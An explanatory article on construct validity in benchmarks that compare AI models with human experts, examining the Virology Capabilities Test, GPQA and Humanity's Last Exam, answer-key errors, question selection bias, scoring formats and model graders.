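# Validating benchmark comparisons between AI models and human experts on specialised technical knowledge

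## What is claimed when a model is said to outscore experts?

Companies that build large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, test them on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a scoring rule. Researchers use benchmarks to compare models. In technical subjects, they often give human specialists the same questions and report which side did better. These comparisons inform decisions about whether a model is dangerous enough to need special safeguards, especially in biology.

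One widely repeated result comes from the Virology Capabilities Test, which the pandemic-prevention nonprofit SecureBio built with several academic and nonprofit partners. According to METR, a research organisation that measures AI capabilities, OpenAI's model o3 outscored 94% of virology experts in early 2025 on troubleshooting questions in the experts' own specialties. The test asks how to find and fix faults in complex virology procedures, often with an image alongside the text. Ho and Berg (2025) explain in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* that many of the questions draw on tacit knowledge (know-how that people learn by doing and seldom write down), and that the makers wanted questions whose answers nobody could find online. The test has 322 questions, according to the trade site eWeek.

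The 94% figure means that o3 scored higher than 94% of the experts. It doesn't show how many questions o3 answered correctly. Ho and Berg quote an average score of 22.1% for the experts, who had internet access and answered questions in their own sub-areas. A model could therefore outscore nearly all of them and still get most of the test wrong.

The description of the result changed as people repeated it. In *AI Outsmarts Virus Experts in the Lab, Raising Biohazard Fears*, the first press report, Chow wrote of a study claiming that models outperform virologists "in problem-solving in wet labs", where people handle chemicals and biological material. The models had answered written questions. BISI's *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a think tank's account of the international report of that name, states that o3 outperforms 94% of experts at troubleshooting laboratory protocols, in a sentence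 that doesn't mention a test. Each change is small, but together they turn a statement about scores into one about laboratory skill, which a reader could easily take as news about danger.

A few terms help keep these statements apart. An item is a single question in a test. The answer key is the set of answers that the test's makers count as correct, which may differ from the answers that are actually correct. The expert baseline is the score that human specialists reach on the same test under stated conditions. The conditions matter because 22.1% with a search engine would be a different finding from 22.1% without one. Elicitation is everything testers do to get the best performance from a test-taker, such as giving a virologist enough time and decent pay, or giving a model a well-written prompt, suitable tools and several attempts. Construct validity is how well a score reflects the ability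 its users think it measures.

### Validity belongs to the conclusion

The idea of construct validity comes from psychology, where testers had to defend measures of qualities that nobody can observe directly. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, imagine a test X that correlates 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed a psychology exam. Reporting this correlation requires only a description of the sample and the conditions. But if somebody claims that X measures proneness to anxiety, there are other possible explanations, such as that X measures academic ambition and ambitious students also sweat when they fail. The investigator needs further evidence to choose between the two. For example, if X does not correlate with vocational aims, ambition becomes a poor explanation.

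The virology result has the same structure. We know that o3 got more of these items right than most of the experts did, but it is an interpretation to say that o3 is better at troubleshooting virology experiments. Faulty items, a question format that suits models, or too little time for the experts could also explain the scores. Cronbach and Meehl stated the general principle: "One does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences." People can draw several inferences from a single test, some sound and others not, so we can't usefully say whether the Virology Capabilities Test "is valid" until someone specifies what they want to conclude from it.

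Forty years later Messick wrote more bluntly, in *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, that validity "is not a property of the test". Scores depend on who responds and in what setting, as well as on the items. He names two threats to validity. A test may be too narrow and leave out part of the ability, as a written test of laboratory work leaves out manual skill. Or its scores may reflect things unrelated to the ability, which can make the test too hard for some people (a chemistry exam in difficult English, taken by someone with limited English) or too easy (a sight-reading exam on a piece the candidate has already practised).

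Irrelevant difficulty and irrelevant easiness deserve particular attention when the two test-takers are a person and a machine. Suppose, as a simplification, that a score S is the sum of the relevant ability A and an irrelevant contribution B, which may be positive or negative. Then

S(model) − S(expert) = [A(model) − A(expert)] + [B(model) − B(expert)].

A flaw in a test distorts the difference between the experts' scores and the model's unless it affects both equally. As a mild example, hours of dense text may tire a virologist but will not tire a model. So a test that ranks virologists against each other quite well can still give a misleading gap between virologists and a model.

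Cronbach and Meehl defined a construct as a postulated attribute "of people", so applying their theory to AI extends it. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) does this by treating construct validity as the degree to which a benchmark score is evidence for claims about what the benchmark targets. The extension seems reasonable, since interpreting a score requires evidence whether a person or a model took the test. However, the familiar evidence about human test-takers may not carry over to models.

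Specialists still disagree about what "validity" should cover. Messick's definition includes both the meaning of scores and the actions people base on them, and Shepard (2016) likewise holds that validation research should examine a test for particular uses. Cizek, in *Validating test score meaning and defending test score use*, objects that this conflates two incompatible concerns: how well the evidence supports what a score means, and how well it supports a use of the score. The disagreement is partly about terminology, but Cizek's distinction is useful here because evidence that o3 really knows more virology than most virologists would not by itself establish which safeguards OpenAI should adopt.

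### From a higher score to a greater danger

Kane (1990), in *An Argument-based Approach to Validation*, turned these ideas into a working method. The tester writes down every inference that leads from the score to the decision, and the assumption behind each one, then puts most of the effort into checking the assumptions that look weakest, because the whole argument is "no stronger than its weakest links". Kane's example is an algebra test that a college uses to place new students in either a calculus course or a remedial one. The placement makes sense only if calculus requires algebra, the test measures the algebra required, and the cutoff score is in the right place. It also relies on assumptions that are easy to leave unstated, such as that the remedial course teaches the missing algebra. Hardly anyone doubts that calculus requires algebra, so further proof of that would add almost nothing,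 whereas evidence about the cutoff could add a good deal.

The same exercise for a model that outscores experts gives a chain of six assumptions between the higher score and a greater danger:

1. The answer key is right, and the items call for real expertise.
2. The format is fair to both sides. Some tests, for instance, count an item as right only if the test-taker judges every one of several statements correctly, and that rule may cost people and models different amounts.
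3. The testers got the best out of both sides. The experts had time and a reason to try; the model had good prompts and tools, and had not met the questions in its training data.
4. The scores mean the same thing. Equal scores reflect equal ability in a person and in a model, even if the two arrive at their answers by different routes.
5. Knowledge becomes practical success, so that somebody with the model at hand can do the work as well as describe it.
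6. Practical success changes the risk. The people who gain from the model include some who would do harm, and lack of know-how was what held them back. Ho and Berg report the objection that laboratories and equipment are the real obstacle.

The later assumptions depend on the earlier ones. In Kane's example, evidence that the placement test mostly measures reading would cast doubt on its conclusions about both algebra and calculus. If the test only predicted calculus results badly, perhaps because the lecturer teaches the necessary algebra anyway, the claim about algebra could still hold. Similarly, a bad answer key undermines every conclusion drawn from the score. But a disappointing laboratory trial, like the one METR describes in which AI gave 153 novices no significant advantage in completing the core tasks as a set, does not show that the model lacked the knowledge.

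Long chains of assumptions are also weak because each added assumption lowers the chance that all of them hold. If each of six assumptions has a 90% chance of holding, given that the earlier ones hold, the chance that all six hold is 0.9⁶, or about 53%. At 80% each, it is about 26%. These numbers are illustrations, not estimates, since most of the assumptions can hold to some degree. If an assumption fails, that removes one argument that the model is dangerous but does not show that the model is safe. A careless test may even have missed ability that a better one would have found.

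An invented example shows how errors in an answer key can account for most of a model's lead over experts. A cookery school writes 100 multiple-choice questions about bread that has gone wrong, and gives them to twenty professional bakers and a language model. The bakers average 55 and the model scores 80. A newspaper reports that amateurs using the model can now bake better than professionals. But the school copied its answer key from a popular handbook that is wrong on 30 of the questions. One of these concerns a rye loaf that is gummy when the baker slices it an hour after baking. The handbook recommends a longer bake, but in this example the loaf only needed to rest until the next day. The model learned from the handbook and matches the key on 27 of the 30 faulty questions, while the bakers answer from experience and match it on an average of 3. On the other 70 questions, the model scores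 53 and the bakers average 52.

The school then corrects the answer key. The bakers were right on 25 of the 30 disputed items and the model on 2, so the bakers win by 77 to 55. The newspaper's conclusion would be wrong even if the format was fair and the twenty bakers tried their hardest. A longer test would not have helped, because a thousand items from the same handbook would give the model the same false lead with a smaller margin of error.

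Published benchmarks often leave much of this chain undocumented. Bean and colleagues had 29 reviewers examine 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. Only 53.4% of the articles offered any evidence of construct validity, 32.4% compared models with a human baseline, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. These percentages are approximate, because agreement between two reviewers of the same article was moderate (0.52 on a chance-corrected scale where 1 is perfect). They also describe language-model benchmarks in general, and biology benchmarks may be better or worse.

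### How quickly models passed the experts

GPQA is a multiple-choice science test that specialists with PhDs wrote to be hard to answer with a web search. *FrontierScience*, an OpenAI paper by Wang, Lin and colleagues, reports that GPT-4 scored 39% when the test came out in November 2023, against an expert baseline of 70%, and that GPT-5.2 scored 92% two years later.

Wang and colleagues also gave GPT-5.2 new research problems that should each take a scientist at least three to five hours, and it solved 25% of them. This is lower than its 92% on GPQA partly because the team discarded or reworked problems that OpenAI's own models already handled well. Even so, "expert-level science" would have been a poor description of what the GPQA score showed.

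When models still scored below experts, developers could point to the low scores to help rule out a danger, as METR recounts. That inference takes fewer steps than inferring danger from a high score, because a well-tested model that cannot answer written questions about a procedure is unlikely to guide a novice through it. Ho and Berg accordingly treat poor scores as a good sign and high ones as highly ambiguous. Companies have already had to act on that ambiguity. According to Transformer's *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, OpenAI released GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent with extra precautions because it could not rule out that they would help someone make a biological weapon, though it could not prove that they would.

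## Are the questions correct, and do they test expertise?

Inferring greater danger from a higher score assumes, first, that the answer key is right and that the questions require real expertise. GPQA is a good benchmark for examining both parts of this assumption because its developers measured how often specialists agreed with the key. David Rein and seven colleagues built it in 2023 from questions in biology, physics and chemistry, and one of them later described the procedure and its weak points in a post on an NYU site.

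A specialist writes a question, a second specialist in the same field answers it and comments, and the writer revises it once. A third specialist then answers the revised version. Three skilled people from other fields also attempt it, with web access and a large bonus for a correct answer. They spend over 35 minutes per question on average. If the specialists succeed and the outsiders fail, the question probably has one correct answer, and finding it probably takes training.

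The specialists matched the writer's answer 65% of the time. In a quarter of the mismatches they described a mistake of their own, and counting those cases as agreement raises the figure to 74%. The outsiders matched it 34% of the time, according to Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark*, a results page from a company that tests models. The 31-point gap between specialists and determined outsiders is good evidence that the questions test expertise.

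The 65% is hard to interpret because people use it for two conflicting purposes. When it serves as a human baseline, every mismatch between an expert's answer and the answer key counts as the expert's error, but when it serves as a check on the questions, every mismatch counts as a possible fault in the question. The NYU post uses it the second way to estimate that up to 35% of questions contain mistakes, or 26% after excluding the slips that experts admitted. If all of that 26% were faulty, the specialists answered 65 of every 74 sound questions correctly, or 88%. If no questions were faulty, they answered 65% correctly. Their true accuracy lies somewhere in that range (assuming they never matched a faulty key), and the agreement rates alone can't narrow it.

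### Choosing questions by who answered them

All these percentages describe the full collection. The team also released a main set of 448 questions, a count that appears on Mercor's *GPQA Diamond* leaderboard, and a "Diamond" set of 198, which most people use to test models. Artificial Analysis mistakenly attaches the 65% to the Diamond set, which the team selected based on the specialists' answers. The team included a question only if both specialists were right, or if one was right and the other had made a demonstrable mistake. The specialists' own score on Diamond therefore can't fall below 50%, whatever they know, and part of it is luck.

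Selecting questions by how specialists answered them can substantially inflate those specialists' scores. Suppose two specialists each have a 60% chance of correctly answering any one of 100 equally hard questions. On average, both will be right on 36 questions, just one on 48, and neither on 16. If the test's makers keep the 36, plus the quarter of the 48 on which the specialist who was wrong admits a slip, 48 questions remain. The two specialists gave 84 right answers out of 96 on these, or 87.5%, but a new pair of equally good specialists would still get about 60%. Real questions vary in difficulty and some are faulty, so filtering them leaves an easier and sounder set, on which a new pair would also do a little better. But some of the original pair's gain would not carry over to the new pair.

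A fair baseline for Diamond therefore has to come from specialists who did not help select its questions. The 70% quoted in *FrontierScience* may be such a baseline. Inside Job's leaderboard, *GPQA Diamond* (2026), lists 69.7% for "PhD-level experts" but doesn't say who tested them, which is weak evidence for a number that many claims about superhuman science depend on.

Humanity's Last Exam has the opposite bias. It is a set of 2,500 very hard questions that the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI collected from nearly 1,000 contributors. Several leading models attempted each question before any reviewer saw it (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025, *Humanity's Last Exam*). A short-answer question went forward only if every model failed, and a multiple-choice question only if at most one model succeeded. More than 70,000 attempts produced about 13,000 questions that passed. GPT-4o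 scored 2.7% on the finished exam and o1 scored 8.0%, but the questions had been picked because those same models got them wrong. The paper acknowledges that the low scores are partly by design.

Questions qualified by defeating particular models, but no specialist had to fail them, so a comparison between specialists and those models would be unfair to the models. The disadvantage is smaller for newer models but probably remains, since models tend to fail on similar questions. Phan and colleagues nevertheless describe the low scores as showing a significant gap between models and "the expert human frontier". The collection process establishes that each question's contributor claimed to know the answer, not that a single specialist could answer most of the questions in her field, which would be much harder.

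Keeping only the questions that models fail also concentrates errors. Suppose contributors submit 1,000 questions, 50 of them with a wrong answer key, and the models solve 80% of the other 950. The filter discards 760 sound questions and leaves 190. Nearly all of the 50 with wrong keys survive, because a model that answers them correctly appears to fail. The share of questions with wrong keys rises from 5% to about 21%. Careful checking afterwards could lower it, but the exam's reviewers didn't have to verify solutions that would take more than five minutes to check. The organisers later paid people to report errors and had students work through a sample of questions in full.

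### What a wrong key does to a comparison

If the answer key is wrong on 10 of 100 questions, a test-taker who answers every question correctly scores about 90. A test-taker who scores 96 must have matched at least six of the wrong answers, perhaps by sharing a misconception with the question writers, guessing well, or having seen the key.

More generally, let *e* be the share of wrong keys, *a* a test-taker's accuracy on the sound questions, and *m* the rate at which its answers match the wrong keys. Then

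score = (1 − e)a + em,

and the model's lead over the experts is

(1 − e)(a_model − a_expert) + e(m_model − m_expert).

When neither the model nor the experts match the wrong answer keys, the errors shrink the real gap only a little. The serious distortion comes from the second term, which accounted for 24 points of the model's 25-point lead in the bakery example.

The NYU post estimates that between 74% and 100% of the questions in GPQA Diamond are sound, probably near the top of that range, though its author calls that an intuition. Models now score high enough for the exact share to matter. The *GPQA Diamond* page from Vals AI, another company that tests models, lists the benchmark as saturated, meaning that scores are too high to distinguish the best models. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview ranks first with 95.45%, or 189 of 198 questions. If more than nine answers in the key are wrong, Gemini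 must have matched some of the wrong ones.

In the worst case, 51 of the 198 keys are wrong. If experts who score 70% overall matched none of the wrong keys, they answered about 139 of the 147 sound questions correctly, or 95%. Gemini's accuracy on those 147 is between 94% and 100%, so most or all of its 25-point lead disappears. But Gemini would have needed to match at least 42 of the 51 wrong keys while the experts matched none, which is hard to believe unless the model had learned the key. If only ten keys are wrong, the experts' accuracy on the sound questions is at most 74%, Gemini's is at least 95%, and a lead of about 21 points remains. So if the 70% is a fair baseline, errors at any plausible rate don't overturn the result on Diamond, but they do make it pointless to argue over whether a model scored 95% or 96%. The NYU post suggests that gains beyond the ceiling come largely from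 better predicting the question writers' mistakes.

A faulty question can still have a usable answer key. One GPQA question on quantum computing used the wrong term and contained an incorrect coefficient. The second of the two specialists pointed out the wording, but the single round of revision was over, so the error stayed in. A physicist who contacted the team after release reported being able to identify the intended answer anyway, by working out which options satisfied the necessary conditions.

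Humanity's Last Exam has more serious problems. In 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse audited its 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions, using independent specialists and a literature-search agent called Crow. Published research directly contradicted around 30% of the official answers and supported around 50%, and the remaining 20% depended on interpretation (Ríos, 2025, *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam*). FutureHouse then released a smaller, vetted set of questions (The Decoder, *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*).

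Phan and colleagues, who maintain the benchmark, replied in a revised version of their paper. Experts disagreed with the answer key on 15.4% of their final sample of 300 questions (plus or minus about four points), after each question's author had a chance to respond. The rate was about 18% for biology, chemistry and health questions. It rose to 25% if one dissenting reviewer was enough to flag a question, which they say is close to what FutureHouse did. Their objection to relying on a single reviewer has merit, since in several cases one reviewer knew of something that settled the matter and that the others had missed, such as a decades-old paper. But contributors could earn prize money and co-authorship for their questions, so they were not neutral when defending them. If the key was wrong on all of the disputed 18%, a perfect solver would score about 82% in those subjects.

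In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) at the Chinese company Alibaba checked all 2,500 questions. They passed 668 as released, repaired 1,143 and marked 689 as uncertain. Some repairs changed only the worked solution, which doesn't affect scores, so the change in models' accuracy is a better guide to how many questions had faults that affected scores. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 14% to 52% on the questions where the team had changed the wording or the answer, and from 33% to 43% on the whole text-only exam. If the whole rise came from the changed questions, they make up about a quarter of the exam, and the other models' scores mostly give a similar fraction. Biology and medicine did badly. Among the questions in those subjects that failed the initial check, the reviewers judged 38% of the answers wrong.

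The corrections barely changed the models' order. All seven in the main results table gained about 8 to 12 points, and none overtook another. Other audits had similar results. Epoch AI, a research organisation, corrected errors in 42% of the problems in its FrontierMath benchmark, and scores rose while rankings stayed broadly similar (Backlist, *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*). In a medical benchmark examined in *From Small to Large* (2026), removing 125 questions with suspect answer keys raised each of twelve models' scores by two or three points and left their order almost unchanged.

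That is reassuring for a developer who wants to know which model is best, but not for a comparison with experts. Models learn from much the same text, so a wrong key tends to affect their scores similarly, but there is no reason to expect the same effect on the score of a chemist who answers from experience. If a benchmark's makers correct the key, they also have to re-mark the experts' original answers. Otherwise the model gains ten points from the correction while the expert baseline stays where it was.

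Model-based audits can miss the errors that give models a false lead over experts. They usually look for questions on which many models give the same answer and that answer differs from the key, so they miss wrong keys that match the models' answers. The medical audit partly allowed for this. Its auditor, Claude Opus 5.5, judged 612 questions, including 60 chosen at random from those that all twelve models had answered "correctly". A second reviewer, instructed to defend the published key, rejected 11 of the auditor's 136 flags. However, an auditor that is itself a language model may share the other models' misconceptions, so it would be useful for human doctors to judge the remaining 125 flagged questions.

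Agreement among models is weaker evidence of an error in the answer key than it may seem. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026), an audit of cybersecurity benchmarks, flagged each question on which at least half the models chose the same answer and that answer differed from the key. Among roughly 1,000 of these, it found the key wrong in 23.8% of cases and right in 65.4%, so the models that agreed were usually wrong. The audit rightly does not apply the 23.8% to the benchmarks as a whole, because it selected questions on which models disagreed with the key. For the same reason, 125 out of 612 is weak evidence of the medical benchmark's overall error rate.

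Known wrong keys can be used to measure *m* directly. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) applies a statistical model that relates a test-taker's ability to the chance of a right answer on each question. Across 114 models and seven benchmarks, 95% of the 200 most suspicious questions had bad labels. One reward model, a system that grades other models' answers, agreed with the bad labels 78% of the time, compared with 38% for its peers. Probably either its training data included the benchmark or its developers had tuned it too closely to the test. Anyone comparing a model with experts could run the same check on both, provided the test has enough known errors.

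### Expertise or obscure recall?

A question with a correct answer key can still be a poor test of expertise. The instructions for Humanity's Last Exam allowed trivia as long as it was difficult. One sample question is about how many paired tendons are supported by a small bone near a hummingbird's tail. Someone who knows this is probably an expert on bird anatomy, but an excellent bird anatomist might well have to look it up. In the Hacker News discussion *About 30% of Humanity's Last Exam chemistry/biology answers are likely wrong*, the commenter Metacelsus complained about "gotchas", such as a question on the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002. The answer is oganesson, which physicists have only ever made a few atoms of at a time.

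Questions like these favour whoever has read the most, which will always be the model. That is fair if the claim is only that the model knows more facts than a specialist, but it is a problem if the claim is that the model has a specialist's judgement. *GPQA is not a reasoning benchmark*, an article in the newsletter From the New World, makes a similar complaint, arguing that high GPQA scores show information retrieval beyond what search engines can do. That seems about half right. The outsiders' failure shows that a determined person with a search engine can't easily find the answers, but it doesn't show whether they lacked knowledge or the ability to reason with it. The quantum computing question, at least, rewarded working through the options.

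Question writers who want to test judgement usually start from a problem they have met in their own work. To take an invented example from pottery, "In which year did a certain guild publish its table of glazes?" tests recall, while "The glaze has come out with pinholes, but only on the pots from the top shelf. What should the potter change first?" draws on tacit knowledge. The second question tests expertise much better but is much harder to mark, because one good potter might lengthen the firing and another might move the pots. Phan and colleagues report that some contributors dealt with this by asking for the most plausible of several options. Specialists then have to weigh the options against each other, but the best one need not be beyond dispute.

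An answer key is harder to check when little has been written about the subject. Humanity's Last Exam deliberately includes questions based on contributors' hands-on experiments, and its maintainers say that outside reviewers and literature searches often can't confirm the answers. FutureHouse's audit may therefore have flagged some correct answers as conflicting with the literature, though the maintainers' own figure of 18% suggests that many of the flagged answers were wrong.

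One correction by Zhai and colleagues could penalise practical experience. The question concerned speculative decoding, in which one model drafts text and another accepts or rejects each piece. Respondents had to give the fraction of the draft that is accepted when the same model does both jobs. The original key said slightly less than 1, because different calculation routines on the hardware give slightly different results. The reviewers changed it to exactly 1, which is right in theory. An engineer who had run the system might well give the original answer, which matches how it behaves in practice, and would now lose the mark.

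The Virology Capabilities Test has the same problem on a larger scale. The virologists averaged 22.1%, which would leave up to 78% of the questions in doubt by the reasoning GPQA applies to its own experts' 65%. The 78% is very likely far too high, because the questions were meant to be extremely hard and a strict scoring rule can also lower scores. But the experts' scores still can't show that the answer key is correct. Confidence in the key has to come from specialists who have examined each answer and the reasoning behind it.

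Even if each question is good, the set may not represent the field. Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 benchmarks, which they selected from 46,114 conference articles by keyword search, screening with GPT-4o mini, and a final review by people with matching expertise. Of these benchmarks, 12.3% took their questions entirely from readily available data, and only 17.1% used any random sampling from a defined range of tasks. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks. Most of the articles (78.2%) defined the ability their benchmark was meant to measure, but the reviewers considered nearly half of those definitions contested.

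In 42.6% of the benchmarks, at least some of the questions came from an earlier benchmark, and any errors in the answer keys may have been copied with them. The item response audit traced some of the bad labels it found to such copying. Only about a third of the articles included a human baseline, so most of the benchmarks lack even a rough check on whether people with the relevant training would do well.

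The review covers peer-reviewed work at leading AI conferences, so it may miss benchmarks that AI companies release independently or that appear in specialist journals. Tests of dangerous biological knowledge often come from these sources.

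## Does the question format favour people or models?

Even sound, well-chosen questions can favour people or models through their format. A single-choice question has one right option. A multiple-response question lists several statements, and the test-taker judges each one true or false. A short-answer question asks for a number, a name or a phrase, and a long-answer question asks for several paragraphs. These formats differ in how much guessing can raise a score, what clues they give, and how reliable the grading is. Researchers have mostly measured these effects on models alone, so it is often unclear which side a format favours.

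### Choosing one option

A blind guess is right 25% of the time with four options and 10% of the time with ten. If someone knows a share *k* of the answers and guesses blindly on the rest, the score with four options is

score = k + (1 − k)/4.

GPQA has four options per question, so by this formula the outsiders' 34% corresponds to knowing 12% of the answers and the specialists' 65% to knowing 53%. The 31-point gap in scores therefore reflects a 41-point gap in knowledge, and Gemini's 25-point lead over the 70% baseline on GPQA Diamond would become about 33 points. Blind guessing narrows the gap between strong and weak test-takers, so it can't explain the models' lead.

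Few guesses are completely blind, though, because the options contain clues. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, trained a small language model, Qwen3-4B, on part of each benchmark to pick the right option without seeing the question, then tested it on the rest. It got 51% right on MMMU-Pro, which has ten-option questions about images, without seeing the images either. It got 41% on MMLU-Pro, a broad academic test with ten options, and 39% on the older MMLU, which has four. Going from four options to ten cut the score expected from random guessing from 25% to about 10% but left the model's score about the same, possibly because GPT-4 Turbo wrote the additional wrong options for MMLU-Pro and they differ from the right answers in ways a model can learn.

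People use such clues too. Educators call this test-wiseness, the skill of gaining marks from a test's form rather than from knowledge of its subject. *BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) cites education research describing students with partial knowledge who look for patterns or pick the odd one out. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), a study of whether AI helps novices answer biology questions, reports a similar case. One novice who had a search engine but no AI found it easier to rule options out than to find the right one, and so "mostly focused on the answers, rather than the scenario itself".

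So test-wiseness doesn't automatically favour the model. But Qwen3-4B had many solved examples from the same benchmark, which a specialist who sits a test once doesn't have. Training a model on large collections of exam questions may give it similar practice, although the experiment doesn't show that any developer has done this.

However, a model need not use a shortcut just because one exists, as Chandak and colleagues accept. Without the special training, Qwen3-4B got only 23% on MMLU-Pro from the options alone. Balepur and colleagues add that answering from the options can take real knowledge. In one of their examples, the options are styrofoam plates, motor oil, medicine and a soda can. A model might take a shortcut and choose the can because it is the only drink, or it might infer that the missing question is probably about recycling and answer that.

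To separate the two, they asked three leading models to answer from the options alone and to guess the question. They counted a shortcut only when the models answered correctly but guessed the wrong question. On TruthfulQA, a test about common misconceptions, this cut the share of suspect questions from 83% to 6%. They then gave ten models the full questions from twelve benchmarks. Accuracy averaged 73% on the questions with shortcuts and 77% on the others, the reverse of what we'd expect if the models were exploiting the shortcuts. This isn't conclusive, because the questions with shortcuts may have been harder. But shortcuts probably explain much less of a leading model's score than we might infer from the 51% on MMMU-Pro.

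Bad writing in the questions seems to matter more. The tool BenchMarker uses language models to check questions against 19 rules from education research. For example, a question must have one right answer, the wrong options must be believable, and the question's grammar must fit every option. Models averaged 75% on questions that broke two or more rules and 84% on the rest. One MMLU-Pro question asks how much an element's atomic number changes. The answer marked right is "zero", but "does not change" is also an option and is marked wrong. Both models and physicists can lose the mark even if they know the physics.

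Balepur and colleagues didn't give the flawed questions to specialists, so we don't know whether the flaws lower specialists' scores or models' scores more. A specialist might recover the intended meaning from experience, or might notice an ambiguity that a model misses. BenchMarker's individual verdicts also warrant some caution, because the best single model agreed only moderately with human annotators on rule violations (0.53 on a chance-corrected scale).

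When Sharma, Wolfers and Yıldız shuffled the answer options on MMLU or always put the right answer at the same letter, the ranking of the models changed (*From Raw Corpora to Domain Benchmarks*, 2025). Testers can average a model's results over several orders, but they can't easily do this with a person who remembers the question.

### Judging every statement

The Virology Capabilities Test and two related biology tests use multiple-response questions with 4 to 10 statements each. According to Zhang and colleagues, the experts and the models answered in the same format. The main score gives credit only if the test-taker selects all the correct statements and no others.

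This all-or-nothing rule has a large effect on scores. If a test-taker judges each of *n* statements correctly with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of getting the whole question right is *pⁿ*.

| Statements per question | Tossing a coin | 75% accuracy per statement | 85% accuracy per statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6% | 32% | 52% |
| 5 | 3% | 24% | 44% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 6% | 20% |

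With five statements, a ten-point difference in knowledge nearly doubles the score, and with ten statements it more than triples the score. These numbers illustrate the rule and are not estimates of anyone's ability. They show why a model that scores twice as high as the experts doesn't necessarily know twice as much.

By the same arithmetic, the virologists could have scored as low as 22.1% while judging most of the statements correctly. They would have needed to judge about 74% correctly if every question had five statements, 69% if every question had four, and 86% if every question had ten.

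All-or-nothing scoring also magnifies the effect of careless mistakes. An expert who knows everything but misreads 3% of statements would get 86% of five-statement questions right and only 74% of ten-statement ones. Errors in the answer key have a similar effect, because a perfect solver is marked wrong on the whole question if one statement is mislabelled.

In practice the judgements are rarely independent. Somebody who misunderstands a problem tends to get several statements wrong at once, and somebody who has dealt with it at work may get them all right. For example, a potter who knows half the topics in a test thoroughly and guesses at random on the rest judges about 75% of the statements correctly, while a well-read amateur judges 80% correctly on every topic. But if a question counts only when all five of its statements are judged correctly, the potter scores 52% and the amateur 33%.

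The rule can therefore favour either people or models. It rewards whoever concentrates their mistakes in a few questions, as a specialist answering in her own sub-area might well do. Models can also misread the format. A novice in the study by Zhang and colleagues noted that Anthropic's model Claude seemed to have missed that a virology question could have several right answers. This is only one anecdote, but testers can easily check for the mistake.

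Partial credit makes the scores less sensitive to these effects. Zhang and colleagues also scored the multiple-response tests by edit distance, the number of statements to add to or remove from an answer to match the key. If the key is A, C and D, all-or-nothing scoring treats an answer of A and C as no better than an answer of B and E, but the first has an edit distance of 1 and the second a distance of 5.

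In the five-statement illustration, the average edit distance is 1.25 at 75% accuracy and 0.75 at 85%. The better test-taker makes 40% fewer errors, which describes a ten-point difference in accuracy more fairly than a nearly doubled score does. But edit distance can reward caution. If two of the five statements are true, selecting none of them gives a distance of 2, which is better than the average of 2.5 from tossing a coin for each statement.

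On all three multiple-response tests, novices with AI had smaller edit distances than novices without it, so all-or-nothing scoring didn't create their advantage. But Zhang and colleagues report only the direction of the difference, and only for novices. Testers could calculate edit distances for the experts and the models from the answers they have already collected. Publishing them would show how much of the models' lead comes from the scoring rule.

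Chandak and colleagues provide some evidence on whether judging every option identifies the questions a model can really solve. They tested Qwen2.5-7B on hard mathematics problems whose answers a program could check, showing it each option separately and giving credit only if it accepted the right one and rejected all the others. It scored about 50%, close to the roughly 52% it got when it wrote its own answers, but the two methods often credited different problems. The averages were close partly because errors in both directions cancelled out. Chance-corrected agreement with the program's verdicts on the written answers was 0.43, compared with 0.26 for ordinary multiple choice. These results may not carry over exactly to the virology questions, where the test-taker sees all the statements together and can compare them.

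### Writing a short answer

Models score lower when a question has no answer options, because a guess is rarely correct and they can't use the wrong options to work out the answer. In a 2025 test, Chandak and colleagues identified 126 questions in GPQA Diamond that were specific enough to answer without the options and had only one correct answer. When they removed the options, accuracy on these questions dropped by more than 20% across the models, and the best models scored 60%.

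Options also help solvers who work the problem out, so shortcuts don't explain all of this drop. The models usually worked out an answer first and, if it wasn't among the options, tried again or went through the options one by one. A chemist whose calculation gives 4.2 when the options are 2, 8, 16 and 32 would do the same.

It would therefore be wrong to compare a model's 60% without answer options to specialists' 70% with them. Specialists would presumably also score lower without options, but Chandak and colleagues didn't test any. Suppose a model falls from 80% to 60% when the options are removed. If specialists fall from 70% to 60%, the model's ten-point lead was entirely due to the format. If they fall to 45%, the lead grows to 15 points, so multiple choice understated it. Telling these cases apart requires testing both the model and specialists on both versions, with different people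 answering each version so that nobody sees a question twice.

A grader also has to decide whether a short answer such as "does not change" means the same as "zero". Language models now do this well if they have the correct answer to compare with. On GPQA Diamond and MMLU-Pro, Chandak and colleagues found that recent models agreed with a human grader about as closely as two human graders agreed with each other. Without the correct answer, models were too lenient, and more than 80% of the leading models' grading errors were wrong answers marked as correct. The experiment didn't test whether the grader would wrongly accept vague answers or answers that list several possibilities.

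In *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats*, Durham University physicists Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues (2026) examined model graders across several kinds of coursework. Five models marked answers to 1,151 school and textbook questions that three people had also marked. Without the official solution, the models' averaged mark was off by 12.7% of the available marks. Giving them the solution reduced the error to 8.3%. The human markers differed from their own majority verdict by 5.1%.

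They then gave the models deliberately wrong reference solutions, for example with a flipped sign, and the error rose to 31.6%. So a model grader tends to carry a mistake in the answer key into its grades, even when the working it is grading is correct.

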